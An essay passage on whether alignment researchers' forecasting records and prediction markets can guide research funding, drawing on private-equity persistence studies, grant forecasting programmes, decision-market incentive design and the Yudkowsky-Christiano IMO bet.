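Persistence among buyout funds started after 2000 disappeared when the analysis used only the results investors could have seen while the firm was raising the new fund. New funds did about equally well whichever performance quartile the firm had been in, and first-time funds did at least as well as any of these groups. A finer measure of returns showed a little persistence, but it came from the worst quartile, so an investor could use it to avoid some bad firms but not to pick out the good ones. Venture funds still showed persistence when the analysis was restricted in the same way, though it was weaker after 2000.

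Picking the right venture firm would be worth a lot. Harris and colleagues compared venture funds with putting the same money into the S&P 500 on the same dates. The top quarter of funds returned on average 2.6 times as much as the index, and the bottom quarter returned 0.41 times as much as the index.

Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, asked how long a record an investor would need. Kaplan and Schoar had predicted each fund's return from the previous one with the equation

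return on fund *N* = *α* + *β* × return on fund *N* − 1,

which treats every advantage as temporary. If *β* is 0.3, a firm whose fund beats the average by 10 points should beat it by 3 points with its next fund, 0.9 with the one after, and soon by nothing. The equation has no room for a firm that is permanently better. It also mistakes shared luck for persistence, because a firm's consecutive funds overlap. Two funds that both owned internet companies in 1999 would both look brilliant.

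Korteweg and Sørensen used a model that separates these effects. On average, overlap produced 44% of the apparent link between a firm's funds. Large, lasting differences between firms remained, with the top quarter expected to earn 7 to 8 percentage points a year more than the bottom quarter. But individual results were so noisy that an investor would need to see 25 or more past funds to identify a top-quarter venture firm with reasonable certainty. A firm that raises a fund every three years would take at least 75 years to build that record, which is longer than the decades a researcher might need to show a small lead in forecasting.

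Harris and colleagues could detect persistence among venture funds, even if it takes 25 funds to recognise a good firm, because they averaged over hundreds of funds. Such an average can reveal a tendency too weak to help much in judging any one fund. The two studies disagree about recent years. Korteweg and Sørensen found that lasting differences shrank most among venture firms and remained substantial among buyout firms, while Harris and colleagues found that only venture firms showed persistence investors could use.

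### Skill or access

A venture firm may keep succeeding because its early successes attract better companies, even if its judgment is no better than its rivals'. For example, two firms that are equally good at choosing companies might make ten investments each, every one with a 10% chance of success. By luck, the first firm has three successes and the second has none. Promising founders now prefer the first firm because of its record, so its next investments each have a 20% chance of success, while the second firm's still have 10%. Over the next 30 investments, the first firm can expect six successes and the second three.

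Ramana Nanda, Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson proposed this explanation in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (2020), using data on individual investments. Each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments predicted up to an 8% higher rate of public offerings among its later investments, though the effect faded with time. The early successes came largely from investing in the right industries and places at the right moment, and firms that had done this once were no better at doing it again. But successful firms did get different kinds of deals afterwards, moving into later funding rounds, when companies have a longer record to judge, and investing alongside more partners.

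Founders' behaviour also fits this account. In *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (2004), David Hsu studied start-ups that had offers from several venture firms. They were about three times as likely to accept an offer from a high-reputation firm, and they gave such firms a 10% to 14% discount on shares. A well-known firm can therefore earn more than an unknown one from the same company.

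The best evidence for skill comes from following people instead of firms. Michael Ewens and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, in *Is a VC Partnership Greater Than the Sum of Its Partners?* (2015), compared the results of individual partners, including those who changed firms. The partner mattered two to five times as much as the firm. This counts against the idea that a famous firm's name fully explains its success, but a partner who moves also takes along her own reputation and the founders who trust her. The lasting differences that Korteweg and Sørensen found don't show that judgment is the cause either, because their data cover only investors' returns after fees, and access to good deals could produce the same returns.

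Both explanations are probably partly right. The fading that Nanda and colleagues found is easier to explain by access than by permanent talent, although a firm can also lose its talent when partners leave. The contrast between buyouts and venture capital also supports access. The owners of an established company can often sell to the highest bidder, while founders have to work with their investors for years and care more about who they are. But far more money has also gone into buyout funds since 2000, and the extra competition could have removed the rewards of skill.

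Whether a venture fund's success comes from access or judgment hardly matters to someone deciding whether to invest in it, because the profits are worth the same either way. It matters a great deal to a research funder, because grants help give researchers access. If a lucky first project has brought a researcher engineers and computing time, another applicant might have done just as well with the same help.

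### What this means for researchers' records

A funder who tests whether researchers' past scores predict their later ones should, like Harris and colleagues, use only the scores he had when he made each grant. If the alignment researcher applies in 2027, a forecast whose outcome arrives in 2029 can't help him decide, and including it would make records look more useful than they are. He should also check whether her old and new projects depend on the same model or the same brilliant engineer, because one piece of luck can then improve both scores. If she still has a lead over other researchers after these checks, he should expect only part of it to persist.

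An advantage of forecasting records over investment records is that more collaborators and computing time don't automatically improve a researcher's Brier score, even though they will increase the number of her projects that succeed. If new resources raise each project's chance of success from 30% to 50% and she changes her forecasts to match, her expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25.

A researcher with more resources can still gain an unfair lead over a rival forecast that ignores those resources. A forecaster who keeps saying 30% now has an expected score of 0.29, which is 0.04 worse than hers, only because she knows that she has a bigger team. The funder should tell the outside forecasters how many people and how much computing time each project has. A well-known researcher also hears about unpublished results informally, and the funder can allow for this by comparing her with colleagues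 who hear the same news.

The effect of attention is harder to remove when the forecasts concern citations or adoption. A famous researcher's method may spread because she is famous, so her optimistic forecasts about it come true. Forecasts about other people's projects avoid most of this problem. A funder could measure the effect of access by pairing equally good applicants, tossing a coin to decide which of each pair gets extra computing time, and comparing the later success rates of the two groups. Fifty pairs might be enough to show a lot, though a single pair would show very little.

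The poor record of mutual funds is weak evidence that researchers lack lasting skill. To beat the market, a fund manager has to know something that isn't already in the price. Active investors as a group can't beat the market, even before costs, so one investor's gain relative to the market is another's loss. Two researchers, however, can both be right about which experiment will work, and both be useful.

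The figure of 25 funds is a poor guide to how many forecasts a funder needs. Venture returns are very noisy because they depend heavily on a few enormous successes, whereas a single forecast can add at most 1 to a total Brier score. But venture returns are noisy partly because they include how much each success was worth, which a Brier score leaves out. In that respect, an investor's record is closer to a record of research taste than a forecaster's is. Alignment research, however, has no equivalent of a company's final sale to measure that value.

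A neglected field offers few collaborators and little attention, so if the alignment researcher builds a good record there, access is a less likely explanation than it would be for the head of a famous laboratory.

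## Using forecasts and markets to decide which research to fund

Hanson (1990) proposed in *Could Gambling Save Science* that scientists bet money on judgments they can't fully explain, as venture capitalists do. He complained that academic institutions reward people for telling a good story more than for being right. Even a researcher with a good track record must usually tell funders in some detail what she will discover and how, so she does her real exploring "on the sly". In a betting market she could bet on her judgment without explaining it, and Hanson hoped that markets would draw on insights too small or "inarticulate" to publish.

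### Betting on disputed claims

In Hanson's scheme, a bank sells coupons in pairs, at $10 a pair. One coupon pays $10 if a claim turns out to be true, and the other pays $10 if it turns out to be false. The buyer keeps the coupon she thinks will pay and sells the other. If the "true" coupons trade at $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance that the claim is true. The bank takes no risk, because exactly one coupon in each pair will pay.

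Hanson's example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an intellectual outcast in 1930, decades before geologists accepted it. With a market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds implying a 20% chance that his theory was right. His critics would have had to bet against him or accept a public price that made the theory look worth investigating.

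Funders would subsidise markets on questions they care about, without having to choose who does the research or how. Hanson imagines a foundation that spends millions on markets about the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle. A laboratory spends about $300,000 on a three-year experiment and finds that the mass is almost certainly below some value. It quietly buys coupons that pay if this is true, publishes the result, and sells the coupons after their price has risen, making $400,000.

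Funding research this way requires a lot of capital up front. In the story, the laboratory buys coupons while the market's chance of a high mass falls from 4% to 2.5%, and starts selling at 0.7%, so it gains around 2.5 cents per dollar of coupons. To make $400,000, it would have to tie up about $15 million. It also pays for the experiment years before it earns anything. Our alignment researcher would need an investor to support her in the meantime, and that investor would face the funder's original problem of deciding whether to trust her taste.

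Hanson's markets work best for claims that evidence will eventually settle. He suggests that someone who thinks an idea is wrong but fruitful could bet that it will inspire something interesting, though he admits such a bet would be harder to judge.

The paper led to real markets. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) quotes an account in which Thomas Pfeiffer told the economist Anna Dreber about Hanson's idea while she was discussing a psychology study she found "cute, but unlikely to be true." She later helped set up a market where traders bet on which psychology findings would replicate. This tested Hanson's forecasting mechanism but not his way of funding science, because somebody else had already paid for the research.

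### Forecasts attached to grants

A much lighter use of forecasts is to have a funder's staff write down what they expect from each grant. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began doing this in early 2016 to make explicit the predictions already implicit in its decisions, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Staff who recommend a grant can add forecasts to their write-up, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in at least two more European countries by a given date. Some forecasts depend on a person's judgment, such as a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think the work "very good" after two years.

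Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, found that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, of which 1,345 were ready to score. They had scored 743 as true or false, and 51% of these had come true. The average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%, which gives a skill score of 0.13.

Most of the remaining error came from weak discrimination. Prieto puts the discrimination term at 0.037, so the calibration error must have been about 0.004. Perfect calibration would have improved the score only to about 0.213. Prieto, who reports that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, wasn't sure that spending longer would be worth the effort.

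Staff were most clearly miscalibrated in their most confident forecasts. Events they called at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight such predictions, but if five came true, chance is an unlikely explanation. A calibrated forecaster who said 95% each time would do that badly less than 1% of the time. Staff may have had a reason to exaggerate, since the forecasts appeared in a document recommending the grant.

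These scores are less trustworthy than scores from an independent record. The person who made a prediction usually decided whether it had come true, and 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, often because staff waited until a grant came up for renewal. Long-range forecasts were about as accurate as short-range ones, perhaps because staff avoided long-range questions that looked hard.

The main change Prieto describes is that staff now have dashboards showing their own calibration and their team's. Prieto advises the typical forecaster to lower predictions that feel almost certain, but mentions no grant decision that the scores would have changed. GiveWell, which recommends charities, had a similar experience when it gathered its forecasts into a database. Of the 660 it had made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had known results. Its staff thought the score was reasonable but that the exercise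 still needed a lot of work to be useful.

The Federation of American Scientists' pilot would give forecasts a bigger role by ranking proposals on their chance of success and their impact. Reviewers completed 19 reviews, assuming that each project would receive $50 million over five years. They scored impact from 1 to 10, with each point doubling the impact. A 30% chance of a result that scores 8 therefore ranks the same as a 60% chance of one that scores 7. Overrating impact by one point distorts the ranking as much as overestimating the probability by a factor of two.

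People can easily differ by that much. When the team asked a few life scientists to rate the scientific impact of an average grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), their answers were 5.2 plus or minus 1.5 points. A difference of 1.5 points means nearly three times the impact.

Reviewers also noticed that a vague milestone is easier to reach, but less valuable if someone reaches it through a loophole. Wu therefore recommends against having applicants write the milestones by themselves. The report's formula for proposals with two independent milestones also needs correcting, because it leaves out the value of achieving both. As written, it would give a proposal no value if both milestones were certain to be achieved.

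The pilot had no control group. Wu suggests that NIH or the National Science Foundation collect forecasts on some review panels without using them, then compare the projects the forecasts would have chosen with the panels' actual choices. Some reviewers particularly liked that the method ignored applicants' reputations and track records. A funder that gave more weight to applicants with good forecasting records would be reintroducing a kind of track record, which these reviewers were glad to see left out.

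### A decision market for two proposals

In a decision market, prices help determine which project gets the money. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) divides the design into a conditional market for each possible action and a rule that turns the markets' prices into a decision. A funder who can afford only one of two projects, the alignment researcher's neglected direction or a rival's more conventional one, would run a market for each and use the rule to choose between them.

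1. He defines success for both projects, for example as a favourable verdict from a named panel in 2029.
2. He opens a market on each proposal. A contract pays $1 if he funds the project and it succeeds, and nothing if he funds it and it fails.
3. When trading closes, he applies a rule he announced at the start. The most obvious rule is to fund the proposal with the higher price.
4. He cancels the market on the rejected proposal and returns everyone's money. The other market settles in 2029.

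Each price should show how likely a project is to succeed if the funder supports it. If the researcher's direction closes at 60% and the rival's project at 80%, the funder chooses the rival's project. This rule doesn't account for how much a success is worth, but the funder could fix that by having contracts pay in proportion to the panel's rating of the project's value.

### When the price reflects the funder's own selection

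A conditional price can mislead the funder even when every trader is honest and well informed. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of success after a favourable site visit and a 20% chance after an unfavourable one, and the two results are equally likely. The funder plans to visit and will pay only if the visit goes well.

Traders know that their contracts will count only after a favourable visit, so the correct price is 60%. But if the funder backed the project without visiting, its chance of success would be

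0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%.

If the funder sees the 60% price and skips the visit to save money, he'll be disappointed. He might also reject a rival project with a true 50% chance. The traders priced the project correctly, since it succeeds in 60% of the cases where he funds it, but he mistook that number for the effect of his funding.

Any information that affects the decision but that the traders don't have, such as a private interview or news that another foundation is interested, can cause the same problem. The funder can publish the visit report while the market is still open, and the price will move to 60% or 20%. If he wants to know what would happen without a visit, he can fund a few projects by lottery before visiting any of them, and run a separate market that settles only on the projects he draws. The price in that market should be 40%.

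### When traders profit from a bad decision

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* traces decision markets to a 1999 proposal by Hanson, who didn't analyse their incentives. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues use the example of hiring one of two developers to explain what goes wrong. The example works equally well for our two proposals.

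Suppose a funder backs whichever of two projects has the higher market price and cancels the market on the other. The prices are 60% for the neglected direction and 80% for the conventional project, but an expert believes the true chances are 70% and 80%. If she trades honestly, she raises the first price to 70%, the funder still backs the conventional project, and she earns nothing because he cancels the only market whose price she disagreed with. If she also pushes the conventional project's price down to 65%, the funder backs the neglected direction and she expects to profit. Her false trade costs her nothing because he cancels that market.

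Chen and colleagues solve this by giving every option some chance of selection and dividing payments by that chance, as with random audits. Suppose the funder backs the higher-priced proposal 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and uses the same kind of automated market maker as the replication markets, with its size again set at 100 tokens. The expert's expected profits are then as follows.

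| Funder's rule | She trades honestly | She pushes the conventional project down to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Always fund the higher price | 0 | 2.2 tokens |
| Choose 90% to 10%, with adjusted payments | 2.2 tokens | −3.3 tokens |

Under the second rule, she expects to gain 2.2 tokens by correcting the price of the neglected direction, regardless of which project is ahead. The false trade now has a 10% chance of counting, with its payment multiplied by ten if it does, so she expects to lose 5.4 tokens on it.

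To reward honest forecasts about every option, the funder has to keep the lottery, even though it sometimes selects the project he thinks is worse. If the projects' true chances of success are 70% and 80%, the lottery lowers his expected success rate only from 80% to 79%. If the worse project had a 10% chance, the rate would fall to 73%.

The less likely the lottery is to pick a bad project, the more the market's operator can lose if it does. With ordinary payments, a market that opens at 50% can lose him at most about 69 tokens. If he draws an option that had a 10% chance, the maximum loss rises to 693 tokens, and at 1% it is about 6,930. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explores using proxy forecasts to avoid the lottery.

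The guarantee also covers only one trade at a time. Someone who trades repeatedly may still gain by misleading other traders and then correcting the mistakes those traders make.

### A market in judges' verdicts

A commenter on an online post-mortem of the alignment field proposed a version of this for alignment grants. The proposal responds to the complaint that the field can recognise good research only by having a few trusted people look at it, which takes too much of their time. The commenter suggested Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth as judges, three researchers with demanding views about which alignment work is useful.

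Traders would bet on whether the judges would approve of each proposal, and a grantmaker would fund the proposals whose markets had the highest prices. The judges would then assess a random subset of all the proposals. The markets on those proposals would pay out, and the grantmaker would cancel the other markets. If 200 researchers applied, the judges might read only 20 applications, but traders would have to consider what the judges would think of any of the 200.

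This design avoids both problems with decision markets. The judges are as likely to assess a rejected proposal as a funded one, so traders can't profit by steering money towards the project they know most about. The verdict also doesn't depend on any private information behind the funding decision. The judges can reach it within weeks because they assess the proposal rather than its results.

The market could also spread the judges' taste without making them put it into words. But a price of 80% would mean only that the judges would probably like the proposal. The market would also preserve their biases, as it would with the REF panels. Our alignment researcher's success would depend on whether the judges liked her neglected direction, regardless of its real value.

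Others in the discussion doubted that the market would solve the field's main problem. One objected that these judges spend little time assessing research now. The proposer replied that reviewing individual projects isn't worth the judges' time while their reviews don't decide what gets funded. The same critic thought the field had a bigger shortage of good projects than of willing grantmakers. The proposer answered that nobody was asking for projects these judges would like, and that funding would attract them. That may be true, but funding would also attract proposals written to please the judges.

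The critic also doubted that a public market would add much information, and preferred forecasts from grantmakers who know the context. Those grantmakers could get quick feedback by practising on finished research. This seems the better place to start, since before anyone builds a market, it would show whether the judges' verdicts can be predicted at all.

The proposer worried that traders would have to lock up a lot of money in markets that never paid out, and suggested giving them extra credit to allow for this. If the judges assess exactly 20 of 200 proposals, a trader who spreads $1,000 evenly over all of them stakes $5 on each, and only $100 of it counts. If the grantmaker lets her stake $50 on each instead, she can lose at most $1,000. The grantmaker has to cap each stake, though, or she could put $1,000 on each of ten proposals and owe $10,000 if the judges happened to draw all ten.

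### Thin trading, manipulation and inside knowledge

Small fields have few traders, and those traders need a reason to spend time on each proposal. Hanson's remedy is an automated market maker, subsidised by a funder, that is always available to trade with. In the replication example, a trader who moved the price from 50% to a correct 70% expected to earn about 8 tokens in a 100-token market. If an expert values a day spent reading a proposal at $400 and each token is worth $1, the market has to be about 50 times as large to cover that day, and the funder could lose nearly $3,500 per proposal. The funder could lose up to $350,000 on 100 proposals, and might do better to pay five advisers for their forecasts and average them.

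A thin market is also cheap to manipulate. Suppose an applicant for a $300,000 grant has a project with a 45% chance of success, and she buys contracts until the price reaches 65% to improve her chances of funding. Even in the larger market, her expected loss is only about $415, and her maximum loss is about $2,260.

Hanson argues that manipulators attract people who profit by correcting them. In his example, a food company wants to suppress evidence that peanut butter is deadly. It could bet against the evidence, but informed investors would take its money, so it accepts the market's odds. The argument is weaker in a decision market where the funder always picks the proposal with the top price. If a trader pushes the applicant's inflated price back down, the applicant may lose the grant. The funder then cancels the market on that proposal, and the trader earns nothing. In the judges' market,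 the trader would still profit from the correction if the judges assessed that proposal.

Hanson isn't much worried by insider trading, because "nature has no insiders". His main concern is a laboratory employee who trades on a secret result before the laboratory does. Grants are different, since an applicant knows about problems she left out of her proposal, and a judge's colleagues may know his opinion. Their trades make the price more accurate, but other traders will lose money to them and may leave the market. An applicant who could bet against her own project might profit from its failure.

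The funder could ban applicants and judges from trading, but the market would then leave out applicants' private judgment, which is part of what the funder hoped to learn. It may be better to let applicants buy a limited number of contracts on their own projects, under their own names, but not let them bet against those projects.

### Impact certificates

An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for a project's good effects. A researcher sells certificates to investors to pay for her work. A funder promises to buy the certificates of projects that turn out well, and leaves investors to decide which projects to back.

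Certificate prices take into account a project's value, which a Brier score leaves out. Suppose the funder will eventually pay $10,000 per unit of value for the earlier projects A, B and C. Ignoring interest and risk, investors would pay up to the following amounts.

| Project | Chance of success | Later payment if it succeeds | Worth to an investor today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
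| B | 90% | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| C | 50% | $300,000 | $150,000 |

If each project costs $80,000, investors will fund A and C but not B. Nobody has to score forecasts about projects that are never run, because investors earn money only from the projects they paid for.

This could suit our alignment researcher better than a committee or an average of forecasts, because she has to convince only one investor. She could also keep some of the certificates and take a lower salary, which would show how strongly she believes in her direction without requiring her to argue for it in writing. However, people can be sincerely wrong, and a researcher with savings can more easily afford a lower salary.

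Someone still has to judge the project's value years later, and investors have to believe that the funder will keep the promise to pay. A certificate also can't be worth less than zero. A project that is equally likely to do $1,000,000 worth of good or $1,000,000 worth of harm has an expected value of zero, but its certificate would be worth $500,000. This matters in alignment, where research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful. The funder could refuse to buy certificates for projects that looked too dangerous at the start, but would have to review the proposals to identify them.

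### A trial with AI forecasts

In summer 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, tried a much cheaper method on real proposals. Its *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 AI safety projects seeking funding. For each one, the company's system forecast whether a named outside organisation or official would act on the project's new work by the end of 2028, in a way that public records would show. It made separate forecasts for no donation, a partial donation and the full amount requested. All 54 forecasts together cost $57.

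| Project | Amount requested | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 1.8 points |
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 points |
| Understanding Trust | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 7.6 points |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 points |
| Forethought | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 0.3 points |

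Tarbell would come first of these five projects in a market that priced only the chance of success with funding, but a donation would hardly change its prospects. A funder therefore also needs a forecast of what will happen without the donation. The last column, calculated from FutureSearch's figures, still doesn't rank the projects by worth, because the outcomes differ in importance. AI Safety Camp needs recognised safety organisations or researchers to adopt two of its outputs, while ControlAI needs 250 parliamentarians to support its campaign statements.

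FutureSearch also warns that AI agents tend to imagine that a project is fully funded, when they should ask what a particular donation would change. This mistake resembles the error about site visits, because a fully funded project is often one that other donors already believed in. The company told its system to consider the effect of the funding decision itself, including how other funders might respond.

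The accuracy of these forecasts won't be known until 2029. FutureSearch also gave three of the projects to Claude Code, a general AI agent, with the same instructions. Claude Code's forecasts assuming no donation were 4, 16 and 17 points higher than those from FutureSearch's own system. The two larger differences exceed the median gain of 13 points that FutureSearch expected from full funding. FutureSearch says its system beats such agents on thousands of other questions, but it is advertising its own product.

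Two of the 18 projects, including Understanding Trust, are research agendas that each go under one researcher's name, so they are closest to our alignment researcher's case. Their forecasts depend on whether recognised people in AI safety adopt the work by the end of 2028, so a correct idea that the field ignores for three years counts as a failure.

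## Whether a prediction record can replace written reasons for an alignment problem choice

Better forecasts and markets would still not settle the funder's original question of whether he can back the alignment researcher on her record, without the written reasons she can't give. The answer depends on what he wanted those reasons for. He uses them to choose among applicants, but they also let critics find errors, let colleagues build on the reasoning, help coordinate the field, and make it easier to hold her to account.

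### What written reasons are for

A prediction record can help a funder choose between researchers, but it helps him much less in choosing between one researcher's ideas. If the researcher brings him several projects, her Brier score is the same for all of them. He could ask her to forecast each one, but as the three invented projects showed, an accurate forecast of success doesn't tell him how much that success is worth.

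Written reasons let critics find a mistake before anyone spends money on it. Suppose a researcher writes that her deception probe catches models that are following an instruction to lie, so it will also catch those that deceive on their own initiative. A reader who knows the benchmarks would quickly question whether the second claim follows from the first. If she had recorded only a forecast, such as a 60% chance that her probe will expose uninstructed deception by the end of 2030, the mistake would appear four years later as one bad score, and nobody could tell from it which step was wrong.

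Colleagues can also apply her reasons to a different method, or use them to carry on the work if she leaves. The conditional forecasts described earlier are the best substitute, but colleagues can learn from them only which test she thinks is important, not why.

Published forecasts can help coordinate a field, since fewer teams need to try an approach that accurate forecasters expect to fail. But suppose five good forecasters favour the same neglected direction. It deserves more money if they have five different reasons than if they all heard the same talk, and their probabilities alone would not show which was the case.

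A prediction record is often more useful than an essay for holding a researcher accountable. A dated forecast that gives a stated outcome a 70% chance is hard to reinterpret later, whereas a researcher who promised "insight into deception" can nearly always claim to have found some. But the record covers only what she chose to forecast. If her method fails because developers won't give anyone access to their models' activations, the funder will want to know whether she had considered this, and can find out only if she wrote it down. A public funder also owes rejected applicants an explanation, and telling them that the successful applicant is usually right explains little.

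### The case for relying on the record

The best argument for dropping the essay is that it is weak evidence of good judgment. People can give fluent reasons for a bad choice, and a language model can now draft a plausible theory of change in a minute, so the essay no longer proves that the applicant thought hard about the choice. The alignment researcher could submit an essay, but she has admitted that the reasons she can list aren't why she believes in her direction, so the funder would be checking an argument that played little part in her decision. Reviewers may also disagree about what they read. In *TASTE*, safety researchers' preferences between proposals matched only about half the time before discussion.

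Applications also take a lot of time. If each of the 800 or so applicants to the Alignment Project spent a week on an application, together they used about 16 years of work to compete for 60 grants.

A prediction record is harder to fake than written reasons, provided that other people write the questions and everyone seals their answers. A person needs knowledge or a great deal of luck to stay ahead of a good rival forecast over eighty independent questions. A forecasting score also depends less on the access that early success brings than a list of successful projects does.

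Using a prediction record instead of written reasons saves less time than it seems to. Making 84 forecasts at ten minutes each takes 14 hours, and someone else has to write and resolve the questions. Still, a researcher can reuse her record in every application, while she has to write new reasons for each project.

These are good reasons not to trust an essay by itself. They would justify replacing it with a prediction record only if people who predict experiments well also choose problems well.

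### From predicting experiments to choosing problems

Alexander Wei's career is a reason to doubt that a prediction record can replace written reasons. In 2021 his doctoral adviser had him forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. He predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a test of competition problems, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* recounts that in July 2025 he led the small OpenAI team whose model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), using a research idea that, according to a colleague, "few believed in". Even after joining OpenAI, he had thought this result "really unlikely in 2025", he said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

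Wei's forecasts were much too low, but he chose his problem very well. This is a single case, and people know about it because he succeeded. Still, a funder who judged him by those forecasts would have had less reason to back him.

Skill at choosing alignment problems also develops more slowly than skill at predicting experiments. Feedback on a choice of problem may take years, so a researcher gets very little practice at learning from her choices.

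A researcher who builds a prediction record in 2026 builds it on models she can test today, but much alignment research is intended for more capable systems that nobody has built. Changes in AI have upset forecasts before. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a series of median forecasts for when an AI would win an IMO gold medal. The median was 2043 in July 2021 and 2029 a year later. A researcher with an excellent record up to 2021 could still have shared the expectations that forecasters abandoned within a year.

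Defenders of prediction records can reply that a poor record is informative even if a good one proves little. A researcher's choice of alignment problem depends on her beliefs about how AI systems work and how they will develop. If results in her own field keep surprising her more than they surprise her peers, some of those beliefs are probably false, and her choice may rest on them. The funder should therefore trust her judgment less, even if her written reasons are persuasive.

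### Yudkowsky and Christiano's Olympiad bet

The alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano tried to use advance predictions to test each other's judgment. They disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive gradually or suddenly. Christiano had argued that the world economy would double over four years before it doubled in one. In their 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone. The disagreement matters for choosing alignment problems because, if Christiano is right, researchers will have years to try their methods on systems that are very powerful but not yet lethal.

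Most of the differences between Christiano and Yudkowsky concerned events that would come too late to be useful. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) explained that they had looked for things Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but had found no clean disagreement that they could settle "before the end of days". They ended up betting on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025, a question neither had studied closely. The IMO is an annual contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems, and about 8% of contestants win gold.

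Christiano's first answer, in November 2021, was 4%. He then looked through past contests, saw that in some years an AI could win gold without solving the hardest problems, and raised his forecast for gold to 8%. He left the chance of an AI solving the single hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

Christiano posted detailed rules for settling the question shortly before the July 2025 contest. They appear in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the page of a play-money market on the bet, where traders were then giving the AI a 45% chance. A company had to build its AI before 15 July, and the AI had to solve enough problems completely, with no partial credit, within the students' limit of 4.5 hours a day. The company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one. The two men had still predicted slightly different events, since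 Yudkowsky meant that the capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI that existed before the contest. Christiano said he would probably have given 10% if companies had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems.

Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. The IMO's coordinators marked its answers but did not check the system itself, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). OpenAI announced the same score, but Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the company hadn't entered the contest and had tested its own model. Neither system solved problem 6, the hardest under the bet's rules. The market settled as "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

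| Question | Outcome | Christiano's forecast | His Brier score | Yudkowsky's forecast | His Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI win gold? | Yes | 8% | 0.85 | 16% | 0.71 |
| Will an AI solve the hardest problem? | No | 4% | 0.002 | None | None |

Yudkowsky predicted the gold medal better than Christiano did, though both would have scored much better by saying 50%. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the result not very clear-cut, because Christiano's main doubt was about the hardest problem.

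### How far the result should move an observer

Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted their views equally should now trust Yudkowsky's twice as much as Christiano's, moving from 50% to 67%. Christiano called this "1 bit of epistemic credit". If no AI had won, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1, and the same person would have moved only to 52% in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky stood to gain more credit because he had given the higher probability to an outcome that both thought unlikely.

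A commenter thought doubling was far too strong and suggested a factor of about 1.05, which would move the observer from 50% to 51%. Christiano largely agreed, replying that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, while the observer wants to know whose overall view of AI is right.

Christiano gave further reasons for caution on the market's page. Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he most disagreed with, and anyone who looks through fifty of a rival's forecasts and challenges the strangest one has a good chance of winning, even if the rival is the better forecaster overall. Christiano also thought he had made the common mistake of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in his own domain. He had corrected part of this mistake within a week, before seeing any new progress in AI. But he acknowledged that progress in AI mathematics since then had been near the 90th percentile of what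 he expected, so both the progress and the difficulty of the test had surprised him.

The choice of problems mattered too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the IMO usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 contest had five easy or medium problems and one extremely hard one. Epoch AI argues that earlier systems could already solve problems like the first five, and that the sixth was far beyond any of them. With a second hard problem, the same systems might have fallen just short of gold, although the gold cutoff might also have been lower.

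An observer who began at 50% should therefore probably end closer to 51% than 67%. The result justifies taking Yudkowsky's expectations about AI progress a little more seriously, but it is almost no evidence about which alignment problems are worth choosing.

Even this much would be hard to say without the written explanations that accompanied the forecasts. Christiano had listed in advance which of his beliefs a gold medal would change. For example, he thought it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, but by less if the hardest problem remained unsolved. He had also explained that a traditional theorem-proving program might win gold in a year with suitable problems, and that he doubted language models could solve hard combinatorics. Language models won the gold, but the problem they failed to solve was a hard one in combinatorics. A list of probabilities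 would not show that he was wrong about the winning method but right about what language models would find hard. By the end, one commenter admitted to having "lost track" of what had caused the disagreement.

### Garfinkel on deference

In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022), a researcher in AI governance, asked how much others should rely on Yudkowsky's judgment, given his past predictions. He argued that Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technological risks was mixed at best, and that Yudkowsky tended to state dramatic views too confidently. Garfinkel's examples included Yudkowsky's early prediction that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction, and his belief that his own team could build human-level AI before 2010. Garfinkel accepted that newcomers reasonably defer to people they regard as experts, but he thought they should be wary of giving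 Yudkowsky's estimates unusual weight.

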